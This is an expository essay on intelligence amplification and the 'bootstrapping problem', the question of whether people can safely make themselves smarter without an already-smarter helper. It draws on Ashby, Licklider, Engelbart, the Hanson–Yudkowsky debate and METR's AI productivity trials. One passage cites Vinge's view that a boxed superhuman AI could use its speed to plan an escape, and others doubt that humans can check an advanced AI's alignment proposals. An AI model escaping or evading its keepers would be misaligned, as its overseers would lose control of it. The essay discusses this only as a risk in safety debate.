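# Intelligence Amplification and the Bootstrapping Problem

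## What intelligence amplification is and why the order of steps matters

Intelligence amplification, also called augmentation, is any deliberate increase in what human minds can understand or solve. Writers on the subject include very different methods, such as better software, drugs, brain implants, choosing an embryo's genes, and copying a mind into a computer. The bootstrapping problem is a possible dependency loop in which safe augmentation requires a capability that only augmentation would supply, or else something equally hard to make safe, such as a very capable AI. Suppose a surgeon wants to operate on a healthy brain to make its owner smarter. Nobody understands the brain well enough to foresee everything the operation would change, so the surgeon might reasonably conclude that the job requires someone smarter than any living surgeon, but the operation is the only way to get such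 a person.

The surgeon may also be able to start with a tool that doesn't alter anyone's brain, such as a better microscope. Using it, the surgeon may learn enough to attempt a modest operation, which may in turn make a more ambitious one possible. Whether such a sequence exists, and whether it reaches far enough, depends on what kinds of augmentation there are and how much each can do.

### Four routes

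*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (TsviBT, 2024) surveyed the proposals, which fall into four groups. The mildest group consists of tools and organisation, which leave the brain as it is. The survey's examples include the printing press, the search engine, the practice of mathematical proof, and git, which programmers use to combine their work on a shared program. A person who dislikes a tool's effect can usually stop using it.

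A second route is to change living brains. Candidate methods include drugs, gene edits to brain cells, transplanted neurons, and electrodes that link regions with no natural connection between them. The subjects are adults, so they can at least agree to the risk.

Choosing genes before birth affects the brain from the start of its development. Parents or doctors would select or build an embryo using a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small statistical effects of many genetic variants. This approach takes about twenty years because the child has to grow up, and the child has no say in the choice.

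The last route is whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to think as it did. Once a brain runs as software, engineers could speed it up, read its internal states, and test changes on copies.

TsviBT also separates methods by where the knowledge comes from. Some require researchers to work out what makes a brain good at thinking. Others copy what already exists in nature. Billions of people already differ in ability, and a statistician can find which genetic variants are associated with high ability without knowing what any of them does. The surgeon's predicament assumes that understanding has to come first, and methods that copy nature cast doubt on that assumption.

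### Within the human range and beyond it

Most of this literature counts gains in IQ points. Test makers fit scores to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 15. About one person in six scores above 115, one in 44 above 130, and one in 32,000 above 160. An IQ gives a person's rank among other people, not an amount of intelligence, so a score of 160 does not mean twice the intelligence of a score of 80. The highest scores are extrapolations because test makers have almost nobody to compare at that level.

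Small gains across a whole population can still matter a great deal. If some treatment raised everyone's IQ by 7.5 points, half a standard deviation, the bell curve implies that people above 160, who already exist in small numbers, would become about seven times as common.

Strong amplification takes people beyond the highest ability found among humans so far. TsviBT puts the target at seven standard deviations above the average, nominally an IQ of 205. About one person in a billion is six standard deviations above the average, or about eight people alive today. Seven corresponds to one in a trillion, and only about a hundred billion people have ever lived. TsviBT aims this high out of a belief that the philosophical problems of building AI safely are too hard for the present population to solve in the few decades available. The target is no higher because going further would add risk for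 no clear need.

The two undertakings also differ in what their makers can check beforehand. Someone raised from an IQ of 100 to 130 would resemble many millions of existing people, whose health and character doctors can study, but there is no such group to study at 205.

### Bootstrapping, and the compiler that needs itself

The word "bootstrapping" goes back to a nineteenth-century figure of speech for an impossible task, lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps. Engineers now call it bootstrapping when they use the product of one round of improvement to carry out the next.

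Programmers' standard example of bootstrapping is the compiler, a program that translates the code they write into instructions a processor can run. They often write the compiler for a new language in that same language. Its code then needs translating before it can run, and the only program able to do that seems to be the compiler itself. Programmers solve this by first writing a crude compiler in another language that already works. It can be slow, and it need only handle a small part of the new language. They write the full compiler using only that part and translate it with the crude one. The full compiler can then translate its own code. As a check, they use the first build of the full compiler to build it again, then compare the two builds. A mismatch means there is a bug somewhere.

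The first step can fail. In *50 Years of Pascal* (2021), Niklaus Wirth recalled that he and his assistants planned to write the compiler for his new language, Pascal, in Pascal itself and then translate it by hand into Fortran, an older language. Fortran had no records, which group related data, and the translation became so cumbersome that Wirth called the attempt "a great failure". They succeeded when they tried again with a local language called Scallop.

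The Pascal compiler needed a translator, but a poor one made by other means was enough. The surgeon's loop breaks in the same way if a modest helper is enough to begin with and unaugmented people (those with present-day brains, education and tools) can already make one safely.

But Wirth's group lost only time and labour when they threw the Fortran version away. An experimenter who makes the same sort of mistake with a brain has harmed a person, can't discard that person, and often can't undo the change. Changes to a brain are also harder to test. Programmers know what a correct translation is and can run a new compiler on a thousand sample programs in an afternoon, but a change in someone's judgement or affections might take years to show, and there is no specification to compare it with.

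Some faults also survive every later round. Ken Thompson showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) that a flaw planted in a compiler can pass to its successors even after the source code no longer contains any trace of it. The human counterpart would begin with value drift, in which changing how a person thinks also changes what they care about, as a side effect. A researcher whose values had drifted a little might then use those changed values to design and approve the next augmentation.

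This is why the order of steps matters more with people than with programs. A sequence can tolerate early mistakes if it starts with reversible steps and moves to irreversible ones only with the knowledge gained along the way. It fails if the reversible steps are too weak to produce that knowledge.

### Ashby's amplifier

In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) asked how builders who were "quite averagely human" could make a machine that solves problems beyond the human intellect. He saw little hope in looking for a genius. Tests found few people with IQs over 150 and none over 200, and he concluded that human intellectual powers are as bounded as human muscles. He supposed that the Romans must sometimes have thought of breeding stronger slaves for heavy work, but the real advance came from steam. A modern workman commands a thousand horsepower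 while his own muscles supply about a tenth of one, a ratio of ten thousand to one. An intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million.

IQ is a scale of ranks, so a score of a million is meaningless, and scores above 200 are missing largely because of how test makers construct the scale. Ashby's main argument doesn't depend on either figure. It starts from the idea that solving a problem is a matter of selection. Ideas are easy to produce. A child who doodles for long enough will write a true equation of trigonometry, along with endless false ones. A mathematician differs from the child in rejecting the false ones. So a machine could take possibilities from any random source, as long as something in it picked out the right one.

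Ashby argued that a machine can do more than its designer could, against the objection that it can select only what the designer made it select. He replied that medieval engineers could have raised the same objection about power. They knew that no machine gives out more work than goes in, yet a man shovelling coal now keeps a whole factory turning. He does it in two stages, using a little of his own energy to release a great deal from the coal. Selection can also work in two stages. A gardener makes one choice when he picks a sieve, and the sieve then sorts every stone from the soil. Similarly, a man who chooses between two plumbers makes a selection of one bit, the information in a single yes-or-no answer. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits.

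In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, published the same year, Ashby applied this to the loop itself. He called anything that keeps a system in a desired state despite disturbances a regulator. Building a good regulator is itself an act of regulation, so it takes a regulator to build one. Ashby argued that the second regulator can have more capacity than the first, so sociologists could build a regulator for society that exceeds the human capacity they start with. His example was a water bath whose temperature needs correcting a hundred times a day. Over a year that takes 36,500 one-bit decisions, while designing a thermostat to make them might take 1,000 bits of selection, so the designer's effort goes about 36 times as far. The difference comes from outside the designer, partly from the water, whose temperature reaches the thermostat directly. Ashby thought genes do something similar when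 they build a brain that learns far more from its surroundings than the genes could have specified.

Ashby's critics could still object that the search would take too long, and he conceded that it might if the machine had to test every combination. A problem with a thousand parts and a hundred options for each has 100 to the power of 1,000 combinations, more than any machine could test. If the parts can be settled one at a time, the machine has only 100,000 options to test, which takes little more than a day at one per second. He believed that social and economic problems can often be solved part by part in this way, but offered no proof.

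The argument shows that a maker's ability does not limit the ability of what it makes, but it does not show that the result will be safe. Ashby imagined a machine coupled to the economy, with a goal that people choose: fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and at least £500 a year for every family. The machine would keep changing the economy until all three conditions held. In the basic design, those trials happen in the real economy, so people live through every arrangement the machine rejects. Ashby recommended searching in a model instead, but his reason was speed. Also, a government that deported the unemployed could meet all three conditions. Preventing such outcomes is part of what researchers now call alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend.

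### Licklider's partnership

Ashby's designer builds the machine and then leaves it to work alone. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider instead wanted people and computers to work through problems together. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results. The computer would do the routine work in between, such as looking up information, plotting graphs and running models to see what a hypothesis implies.

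His evidence was a record of his own working hours that he kept in 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. Once he had to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech through noise, and each experimenter had measured the noise differently. He spent several hours putting the figures into comparable form, and then needed only a few seconds to see what they meant. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he chose which problems to attempt largely by how much clerical work they involved.

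Licklider admitted that a sample of one, himself, was inadequate. Even taken at face value, his record supports only a limited kind of amplification. Removing the 85 per cent of time spent on clerical work would give a person several times as many hours for thought and a wider choice of problems, but the record gives no reason to expect that the person could follow an idea they couldn't follow before. The scheme is still a natural candidate for the crude first version, because it does not alter the brain and the human partner can reject any result that looks wrong.

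Two later writers took up the idea. Sitaker (2018) notes in *Commentaries on reading Engelbart's "Augmenting Human Intellect"* that Douglas Engelbart's 1962 report on augmenting human intellect cites both Licklider and Ashby. Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, used the name "Intelligence Amplification" for the alternative to building AI.

Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary and was willing to concede that machines alone would do the best thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would be doing militarily significant thinking by themselves around 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though Licklider allowed that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". The endpoint of this progression is superintelligence, a mind far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.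 In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good wrote of such a mind, in a passage that Vinge quotes, that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. But people could rely on its advice about control only if they already had good reason to trust it.

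## The argument that there is no safe first step

Good's docile machine raises the same difficulty as the surgeon's operation. People want help with something dangerous, and the helper is also dangerous to make. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Understanding premise: nobody can make a large augmentation safe without being able to predict what it does to the mind.
2. Capacity premise: unaugmented people cannot reach that understanding, or cannot reach it in time.
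3. Helper premise: what they lack can come only from a more capable mind, either an augmented human or an AI.
4. Regress premise: making that helper safely is at least as hard as the original task.

The conclusion is that unaugmented people cannot safely carry out a large augmentation, alone or with help, so they have no safe first step.

This argument is reconstructed from scattered remarks, some about AI rather than brains, and none of the writers below defends all four premises together.

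### Who comes close to each premise

An early form of the understanding premise appears in *Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996), which nevertheless proposed using surgery to strengthen some mental abilities at the expense of others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for his warnings about AI, thought there was basically no way to predict the side effects, and that experimenters would have to try it and see, starting with animals. He was deliberately taking what he called a "cowboy" attitude. Yudkowsky (2008) was stricter in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, arguing that anyone who wants to make an uploaded brain more intelligent must first understand in excellent detail what the brain's high-level functions are and how they contribute to intelligence.

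*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets a very high target because of the capacity premise. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares likewise write that humans are nowhere near solving AI alignment, and that people working on it can't reliably tell whether they have solved it. They compare these people to alchemists, who felt that they were gaining real knowledge of how to turn lead into gold. A surgeon who feels sure that a new operation is safe could be making the same mistake. But Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about AI, and applying their argument to brains requires a further assumption. Doctors can experiment on tissue, on animals and at low doses, and they have often found treatments that worked long before anyone could explain why.

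Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter illustrates the helper premise by comparing upgrading a human brain to superintelligence with enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747. He thought it would be easier to build the aircraft from scratch and then have it upgrade the bird. AI companies have a related idea for alignment. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* calls it "alignment bootstrapping" and describes it as central to the safety plans of Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

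Yudkowsky and Soares use the regress premise to argue against such plans. They say that an AI able to solve a problem the best human researchers cannot would have to be smart enough to be dangerous, and that the researchers could not check whether its proposed solution was safe. Vinge had already doubted that people could get safe answers from a superhuman machine by locking it up. If it thought a million times faster than its keepers, it would have years of its own time to plan an escape.

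Yet Yudkowsky and Soares reject the regress premise when the helper is a modestly augmented human. Such a person would have the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else, and so would start with ordinary human motives. They expect the remaining problems to be manageable if the people chosen are visibly altruistic, the enhancement is slow, and a well-designed institution employs them.

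The modest amplification they have in mind would produce people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann, which would be strong amplification. Yudkowsky had drawn a line at about this point in 2008. He wrote that taking a Nobel Prize winner beyond the human range is different from raising an average person to an IQ of 140 and keeping them sane, because the danger of insanity grows with distance from the brain's natural design. He was not confident that augmentation was more dangerous than AI, and the two positions might be compatible if the method uses only variation that has already occurred naturally. Otherwise, starting with an ordinary human architecture is weak evidence about how the person will turn out.

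### Never, too little, or too late

People who accept the argument may disagree about how severe the limit is. The most extreme view is that unaugmented people could never understand a mind well enough. *but our brain can't understand the picture* (2020) traces this view to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in his 1952 book *The Sensory Order* that a system for sorting things into classes can never explain one more complex than itself. He concluded that a mind explaining itself is a contradiction, and compared this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. On this view, the limit in the capacity premise is permanent, and more time and money would not remove it.

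Hayek's claim is about a complete explanation of the mind, and a surgeon needs much less than that. Mathematicians can still prove many particular statements despite Gödel's theorem, and researchers might likewise be able to predict what one change will do without explaining the whole mind. A laboratory full of people and computers may also be a more complex apparatus than the single brain being operated on. *Beyond Complexity* (2011), a study of Hayek's psychology, notes that he still allowed an "explanation of the principle" for complex phenomena. For example, a person can understand in principle why a river floods without knowing which houses will be under water. This kind of understanding is some help to a surgeon, but the harm to a patient depends on the particulars, so Hayek's distinction does give the understanding premise some support.

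A more moderate believer accepts that people can augment themselves safely, but only by amounts too small to matter. Yudkowsky's 2008 examples are caffeine and piracetam, a drug that some people take to improve their thinking. These may make someone a little sharper, but they won't make anyone much smarter than Einstein. He suggested that the effort might be better spent finding an exceptionally clever living person and putting them to work. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* treats good sleep and brain training the same way. Its author considers ending lead poisoning a priority, but doesn't expect it to raise humanity's maximum intelligence by much.

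This weaker position limits the understanding premise to large changes, but it requires a stronger capacity premise, that people would still be unable to understand a large change after making every small improvement they safely could. Whether that is true depends on the kind of problem. A small rise in ability across the population helps a great deal if many able people can divide up the work, but the ability of the most capable person matters more if one person has to hold the whole problem in mind.

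In another version of the argument, people could eventually take a safe first step, but not before something else overtakes them. Yudkowsky gave this as his main reason for working on AI instead of augmentation. He feared that biology would be slow and that regulators would refuse to approve human experiments, and he noted that even geniuses take years to learn their art. He and Soares now say that making people smarter than Einstein is no plan for surviving an AI breakthrough in 2028 or 2032. They think the augmented researchers might need decades, so they want AI development to stop first. This version adds a deadline to the capacity premise. The regress premise must then cover time as well as difficulty, because a helper that arrives after the deadline is no use. Postponing the deadline could defeat this version without any advance in neuroscience.

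### Whether the conclusion follows

The premises lead to the conclusion only if they concern the same size of step. Plausibly, nobody could safely raise a person to an IQ of 205 without predicting the effects in detail, and nobody today could make such a prediction. But it doesn't follow that there is no safe first step, because a first step could be ten points, from 100 to 110, which is well within the range that doctors can already study. To rule out starting this way, a defender of the argument has to show that the understanding and capacity premises also hold for ten points, or that ten-point steps never add up to a large gain.

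Small steps might not add up to a safe large one, because their risks accumulate. Going from 100 to 205 would take eleven steps of ten points or less. If each step carried an independent 5 per cent chance of a serious fault that nobody notices, the chance of at least one such fault would be 1 − 0.95<sup>11</sup>, or about 43 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance per step, it would be about 10 per cent. Real steps wouldn't be equally risky, because the later ones leave the human range, but the people planning those steps would also be more capable than those who planned the early ones. The four premises don't settle whether the planners improve faster than the task gets harder, which is a question about compounding.

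Another gap in the regress premise is that "at least as hard" implies a single scale of difficulty, on which anyone who fails at one task must fail at everything harder. But making an AI and altering a brain require different knowledge. A team might manage, at enormous expense, to build an AI that predicts the effects of drugs and still have no idea how to redesign a brain without its help. The regress premise therefore has to mean that people who can't do the original task can't safely make any adequate helper, and a single exception would refute it.

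### Safe for whom

"Safe" may mean safe for the person, for society, or for humanity's future. Suppose a company develops a pill that raises the IQ of healthy adults by 10 points for as long as they take it.

Whether the pill is safe for the person taking it is largely a medical question, and doctors can learn a lot about that without knowing how the pill works. If 3,000 volunteers take it for a year and none suffers lasting harm, a statistician can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of such harm over a year is below about one in 1,000. That would still allow up to a million injuries among a billion users. The trial would also miss anything that takes a decade to appear, which might include value drift.

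Even if the pill harms nobody who takes it, it may be bad for society if only the rich can afford it. *AI as IA* (2025), an overview of using AI to enhance people, draws a similar distinction. It connects safety particularly with enhancements that alter cognitive functioning, since these may require more invasive methods, while equitable access is a concern for every kind of augmentation. On a bell curve, people with IQs above 160 would become about 13 times as common among those who took the pill. Vinge feared that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", because humans evolved to treat competition as deadly. TsviBT, in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, replies that wide access would have the opposite effect, since it would make the majority better at restraining the few who misuse their abilities.

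If everyone can afford the pill, so can the people building dangerous AI. TsviBT considers this objection and still expects augmentation to reduce the risk of human extinction. One reason is a reversal test, a type of argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Few people think that making everyone less intelligent would make humanity safer, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the best one. TsviBT also argues that helping takes more understanding than harming. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do afterwards. Extra intelligence should therefore be most useful to projects that are short of ideas, which are mainly the beneficial ones.

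The reversal test compares levels of intelligence and leaves out the transition between them, which may be the dangerous part. The point about knives is also an argument against the pill. If building a destructive AI takes fewer new ideas than building a safe one, a small increase in ability might be enough to build the destructive one but not the safe one. A much larger increase might let people build the safe one first. A ten-point increase could therefore be the worst for humanity's future, even if it is the safest for the person who takes the pill.

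The understanding premise is about what a change does to the mind, so it best fits the medical sense of "safe". For a small change, medical safety is also the kind that people can most easily test through trials rather than predict. The premise is less relevant to whether a change is safe for humanity's future. A scientist could know exactly what the pill does to every neuron and still not know what a billion slightly cleverer people would build. Nobody could have proved that the printing press was safe in that sense either, and doing nothing isn't safe if AI is advancing anyway. At that scale, people can only compare the risks of acting with the risks of waiting.

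### Ways out of the loop

Each of the four premises gives an opponent something to deny, and the main proposals for escape are these:

- People could take small steps, keeping each change close to what they already know and using the gains to prepare the next one.
- They could select from variation that already exists, as parents do when they choose among embryos, without knowing how any of it works.
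- They could copy a working brain into a computer, which might require them to understand its parts but not how those parts produce thought.
- They could check results instead of predicting them, and continue only when thorough tests of the augmented person find nothing wrong.
- They could use a limited helper, such as an AI that is good at biology and poor at most other things.

Selection, copying and checking are all grounds for doubting the understanding premise, while small steps avoid it because they are too small for it to apply. The possibility of a limited helper is a reason to doubt the regress premise. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for such a helper when they say that AI aimed narrowly at biotechnology might speed up work on human intelligence.

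Some writers combine small steps with an AI helper. Cortese, in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, proposes amplifying humans between each round of an AI's self-improvement, so that the two stay roughly equal. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that people and AI do research together, with humans remaining a necessary but "maximally augmented" part of every kind of decision. Both schemes have a timing problem, because a developer can release a new AI model within months, while a change to human biology takes years to test, and a generation if it begins with an embryo. Keeping humans and AI level would mean either holding the AI back or relying on augmentations that act as fast as software.

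### How machinists made a flat surface without one

People have broken loops like this before. In the opening chapter of his collected debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson says that one type of tool "aids" another if people use it when improving the other, and he notes that these relations can form cycles. For example, a lathe needs an accurate screw to move its cutter evenly, and machinists cut accurate screws on lathes. They also need a flat plate to test whether other surfaces are flat, which seems to leave no way to make the first plate.

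The solution is to start with three rough plates. A machinist spreads dye on one and rubs it against another to mark the high spots, then scrapes those spots down and repeats until the two plates match. They may still not be flat, because a bulge in one can fit a hollow in the other, so the machinist also uses the third plate and continues until every pair matches. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the heights of the bulges on the three plates, with a negative number for a hollow. Two plates match when their bulges cancel, so *a* + *b* = 0, *b* + *c* = 0 and *a* + *c* = 0. The first two equations give *c* = *a*, so the third is true only if all three heights are zero. (The machinist also turns the plates between rubbings to remove twists, which these equations leave out.) The finished plates are flatter than anything the machinist had at the start.

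The method is safe because scraping a plate too deeply wastes only some iron and an afternoon's work. The dye shows exactly where the error is, and the machinist can try again as often as necessary. Augmented people would be much harder to check against one another, because three people whose values had drifted in the same direction would agree, and comparing them would not reveal the drift.

TsviBT makes a related distinction between problems that allow many attempts, where people can learn from their failures, and problems that allow only one, where they have to get the answer right by thinking. This is why TsviBT wants better thinkers before anyone builds a superintelligent AI. The pill falls somewhere in between. Researchers can run another trial if the first goes badly, but volunteers can't replace their brains, and nobody can rerun history to see what the pill would do to humanity's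 future. The machinist's advantages are easiest to keep with tools that don't alter the brain.

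## Engelbart's plan to improve tools with tools

The American engineer Douglas Engelbart built a research programme around tools of this kind. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) proposed giving a few researchers a computer with a display screen and having them invent better ways of working with it. They would use each improvement immediately to help make the next one. He thought they could start without waiting for anyone to learn how the mind works, or for computers to become bigger or more intelligent. If he was right, the understanding premise is no obstacle to this route.

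He also doubted that native intelligence was what limited people. Someone from a society without cars or libraries has the same basic abilities as anyone else, but can't drive through traffic or request a book. Culture provides the missing help, which Engelbart divided into physical tools, language, methods of work, and training. He treated a person and these aids as a single system, and hoped to amplify the intelligence of that system. He borrowed the term "intelligence amplification" from Ashby, but added that it did not imply any attempt to raise native human intelligence.

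Engelbart used an imaginary writing machine to explain how one improvement leads to others. Its user sweeps a pen-like reader over printed lines, and the machine types them out again. This saves retyping, and because copying is easy, a writer can put down thoughts in any order and rearrange them later. That makes it practical to keep more elaborate notes and follow more complicated trains of thought. Engelbart expected any single improvement to set off a similar chain of others, and his plan depends on how long such chains run.

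Engelbart recommended starting with programmers. Their progress is easier to measure than a diplomat's because a program either works or doesn't, and better programming tools would speed up the research itself. A team of four to six would work on getting better at whatever programming their own research required. He told them to build "quick and rough scaffolding" because some of their first ideas would turn out to be wrong, and they would learn which ones only after making more progress. Like the crude first compiler, the scaffolding could be discarded without losing much work. Later, one group would keep improving the researchers' own tools while another turned the results into systems for outsiders.

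### Why nobody could design the whole system at once

Thirty years later, Engelbart's *Toward High-Performance Organizations* (1992) described the same scheme as two connected systems. The tool system contains the equipment, and the human system includes skills, methods, language and forms of organisation. He concluded that nobody was close to being able to redesign any major part of the whole in one pass, because all of it depends on human processes. Tools and people would have to evolve together, in organisations that kept working throughout.

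Engelbart's other reason for expecting surprises came from biology. A design that suits a five-foot creature also suits a six-foot one, but it would fail for a creature of one inch or thirty feet. A person the size of a mosquito would struggle to drink from a puddle, because the surface tension would be hard to break and might then pull them under. He believed that computers were changing the scale of the tool system by a comparable amount, so people should expect changes in kind after a long run of changes in degree.

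Engelbart's answer to what to do first is for researchers to build something, use it for real work, keep it if it helps, and let the experience guide the next attempt. They don't have to foresee the final arrangement. The Doug Engelbart Institute, which promotes his ideas, calls the method "build and try", with the developers as the first users.

The example of the giant creature also shows a weakness in this method. A long series of harmless steps is poor evidence about the next one if that step crosses the point where the system starts to behave differently. Researchers who proceed by trial learn that they have crossed it afterwards, so they still need steps they can undo.

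### Improving improvement

Engelbart's 1992 paper divides what an organisation does into three activities. Activity A is its ordinary work, such as designing aircraft. Activity B improves how people do that work, for instance by giving the designers better software. Activity C improves B. For example, an aircraft company might notice that its new software keeps failing because nobody consults the designers before buying it, and change how it chooses and tests software.

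Engelbart said that money spent on A gives a single boost, while money spent on B raises the rate at which A improves, and money spent on C raises the rate at which that rate increases. In mathematical terms, B raises the first derivative of capability and C the second. Suppose a company's capability is 100 and rises by 2 points a year, so that it would reach 120 after ten years. These are the results of three possible investments:

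| Investment | After 1 year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | 120 |
| A: a single gain of 10 points | 112 | 130 |
| B: improvement of 4 points a year instead of 2 | 104 | 140 |
| C: a rate that starts at 2 and rises steadily by 1 each year | 102.5 | 170 |

Investment in C is the best of the three after ten years but the worst after one, which may help explain its neglect. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *The ABCs of Organizational Improvement* calls such investment "barely a blip on the radar" in most organisations.

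Engelbart described the effects of B and C as "single and double compounding", which overstates them. In the example, investing in B makes capability rise in a straight line and investing in C makes it follow a parabola. Neither curve is exponential. Strictly, compounding requires gains to produce further gains, as interest does in a bank account. Engelbart accounted for this separately. He noticed that people in all three activities need to gather, combine and apply knowledge, so a tool that helps with this would also help the people who make such tools. He drew these effects as feedback paths and called the result bootstrapping, but he didn't estimate how strong the feedback would be.

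### Why Engelbart's team did not take over the world

In November 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about why the feedback had been so weak. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that would keep its best tools to itself and use them to make better ones until it could enter and dominate most industries. He thought Engelbart had come closer to this than anyone else he knew of, although Engelbart never claimed that his team would take over the world. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email, but in the early 1970s the team lost most of its funding and dispersed.

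Hanson observed that the tools did not seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving its tools, but the Doug Engelbart Institute says that perhaps no laboratory before or since has produced as many breakthroughs. Both could be right, because a team may have many excellent ideas without coming up with them any faster as its tools improve. Neither offers figures for the team's speed.

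Yudkowsky's explanation was that Engelbart had improved only the visible part of intellectual work. A writer who can cut and paste saves the time once spent struggling with a typewriter. But good sentences and good arguments come from processes in the brain that the writer can't observe, and no word processor of the time improved those. If Engelbart overestimated the visible part's share of the work tenfold, an expected improvement of 20 per cent would have been 2 per cent. Yudkowsky also recalled a science fiction author who had gone back to a typewriter because a word processor made it too tempting to keep revising.

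He compared the tools to an optimising compiler, which makes the programs it translates run faster. If programmers run such a compiler on its own code, it may become 50 per cent faster, but only once, because the faster compiler still makes the same optimisations. Similarly, faster typing lets an office worker do the same work in less time, but it leads to better office tools only if typing speed was holding back their invention.

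Hanson had already responded to a shorter version of this argument. Earlier that month, Yudkowsky had suggested that "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work, explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson was not sure he understood the idea, and he did not see why AIs would gain more from their earlier successes than human teams with tools would. He thought an effective tool requires thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software.

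Either explanation would account for what happened to Engelbart's team, but they have different implications when a machine can do some of the inventing. Such a machine could remove the obstacle if it was hidden mental work. If the obstacle was the need for a large community, a clever machine in one laboratory would still lack most of the knowledge required, though many copies of it might form a community of their own. The two men also argued about emulated brains, which raise the same issue.

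### How far one gain can carry

Yudkowsky described the feedback using the multiplication factor *k* from nuclear physics. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of further fissions that each fission sets off. For tools, it is the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement produces.

If the first gain is *g*, the next is *kg*, the one after that *k*²*g*, and so on. Everything after the first gain is *k* times the whole series, so the total *T* satisfies *T* = *g* + *kT*. When *k* is below 1, this gives

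*T* = *g*/(1 − *k*).

If a tool makes its users 20 per cent more productive and *k* = 0.1, the later gains are 2 per cent, 0.2 per cent and so on, for a total of about 22 per cent. With *k* = 0.5, the total is 40 per cent, and with *k* = 0.9 it is 200 per cent. The feedback therefore adds little until *k* is fairly close to 1.

The formula no longer applies at 1, because the series never settles. Each round then adds another 20 per cent of the original productivity, for as long as the process continues. Above 1, every round adds more than the last. With *k* = 1.1, ten rounds add about 319 per cent in total, and the tenth alone adds 47 per cent. (These sums add the gains together. If each gain multiplied the others, the totals would be somewhat larger.)

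Real feedback is unlikely to have a constant *k*. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a boost of 50 per cent leads to a further 10 per cent and then 1 per cent, so the factor falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Engelbart's advice to pursue the quickest gains first makes such a fall more likely because it leaves the harder improvements for later. The formula also leaves out time. Ten rounds take less than a year if each lasts a month, but two centuries if each requires a new generation of researchers to be born and grow up.

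Yudkowsky also argues that dependence on outsiders would limit UberTool's gains. Suppose a team makes 1 per cent of the progress it uses, and the rest comes from chip makers, other programmers and scientists elsewhere. If the team becomes 50 per cent better at its own share, its overall progress improves by only 0.5 per cent. Similarly, a loop that would have a *k* of 5 if everything happened inside the team has a *k* of 0.05 when only 1 per cent does. Yudkowsky did not think Engelbart could have succeeded even if he had made his own chips and generated his own electricity.

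This is a good reason to doubt that a small group could have got far ahead with 1960s software. It is a weaker objection to Engelbart's plan, in which organisations would pool their work on C because most of it involves no trade secrets. Sharing brings more of the relevant progress into the loop. No member gets far ahead of the others, but augmentation doesn't require that.

A *k* below 1 doesn't rule out bootstrapping either. The gain from tools only has to be large enough to make some other step safe, such as a better way to test drugs, and that step may bring a further gain. Whether 22 or 40 per cent would be enough depends on which version of the capacity premise is true. Faster work helps if people are only short of time, but perhaps not if the problem is too hard for them.

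### What trials of AI tools have measured

Modern AI tools are a better test of Engelbart's plan than the word processor, because they can do some of the mental work that programmers used to have to do themselves. Programmers are also the people he wanted to augment first.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large software projects with strict standards. The developers listed 246 real tasks from these projects, averaging two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose which tasks allowed AI. On those tasks, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. Most used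 Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and versions of Anthropic's Claude model.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 per cent. But tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. Outside experts in economics had predicted a saving of 39 per cent, and those in machine learning 38 per cent.

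The slowdown provides little evidence about tools in late 2026, which are far more capable, and it came from one unusual setting in which the developers already knew their projects very well. The error in the developers' own estimates matters more for Engelbart's plan. He expected that a team making progress would know it without sophisticated measurement, and that more careful science could wait until a year or so had passed without obvious gains. But these developers felt faster when using the tools on their own work, even though they were slower. A team that kept whichever tools felt helpful could have gone through several rounds of changes that made it slower.

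METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The returning developers took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI (confidence interval: 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the new ones 4 per cent less (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero.

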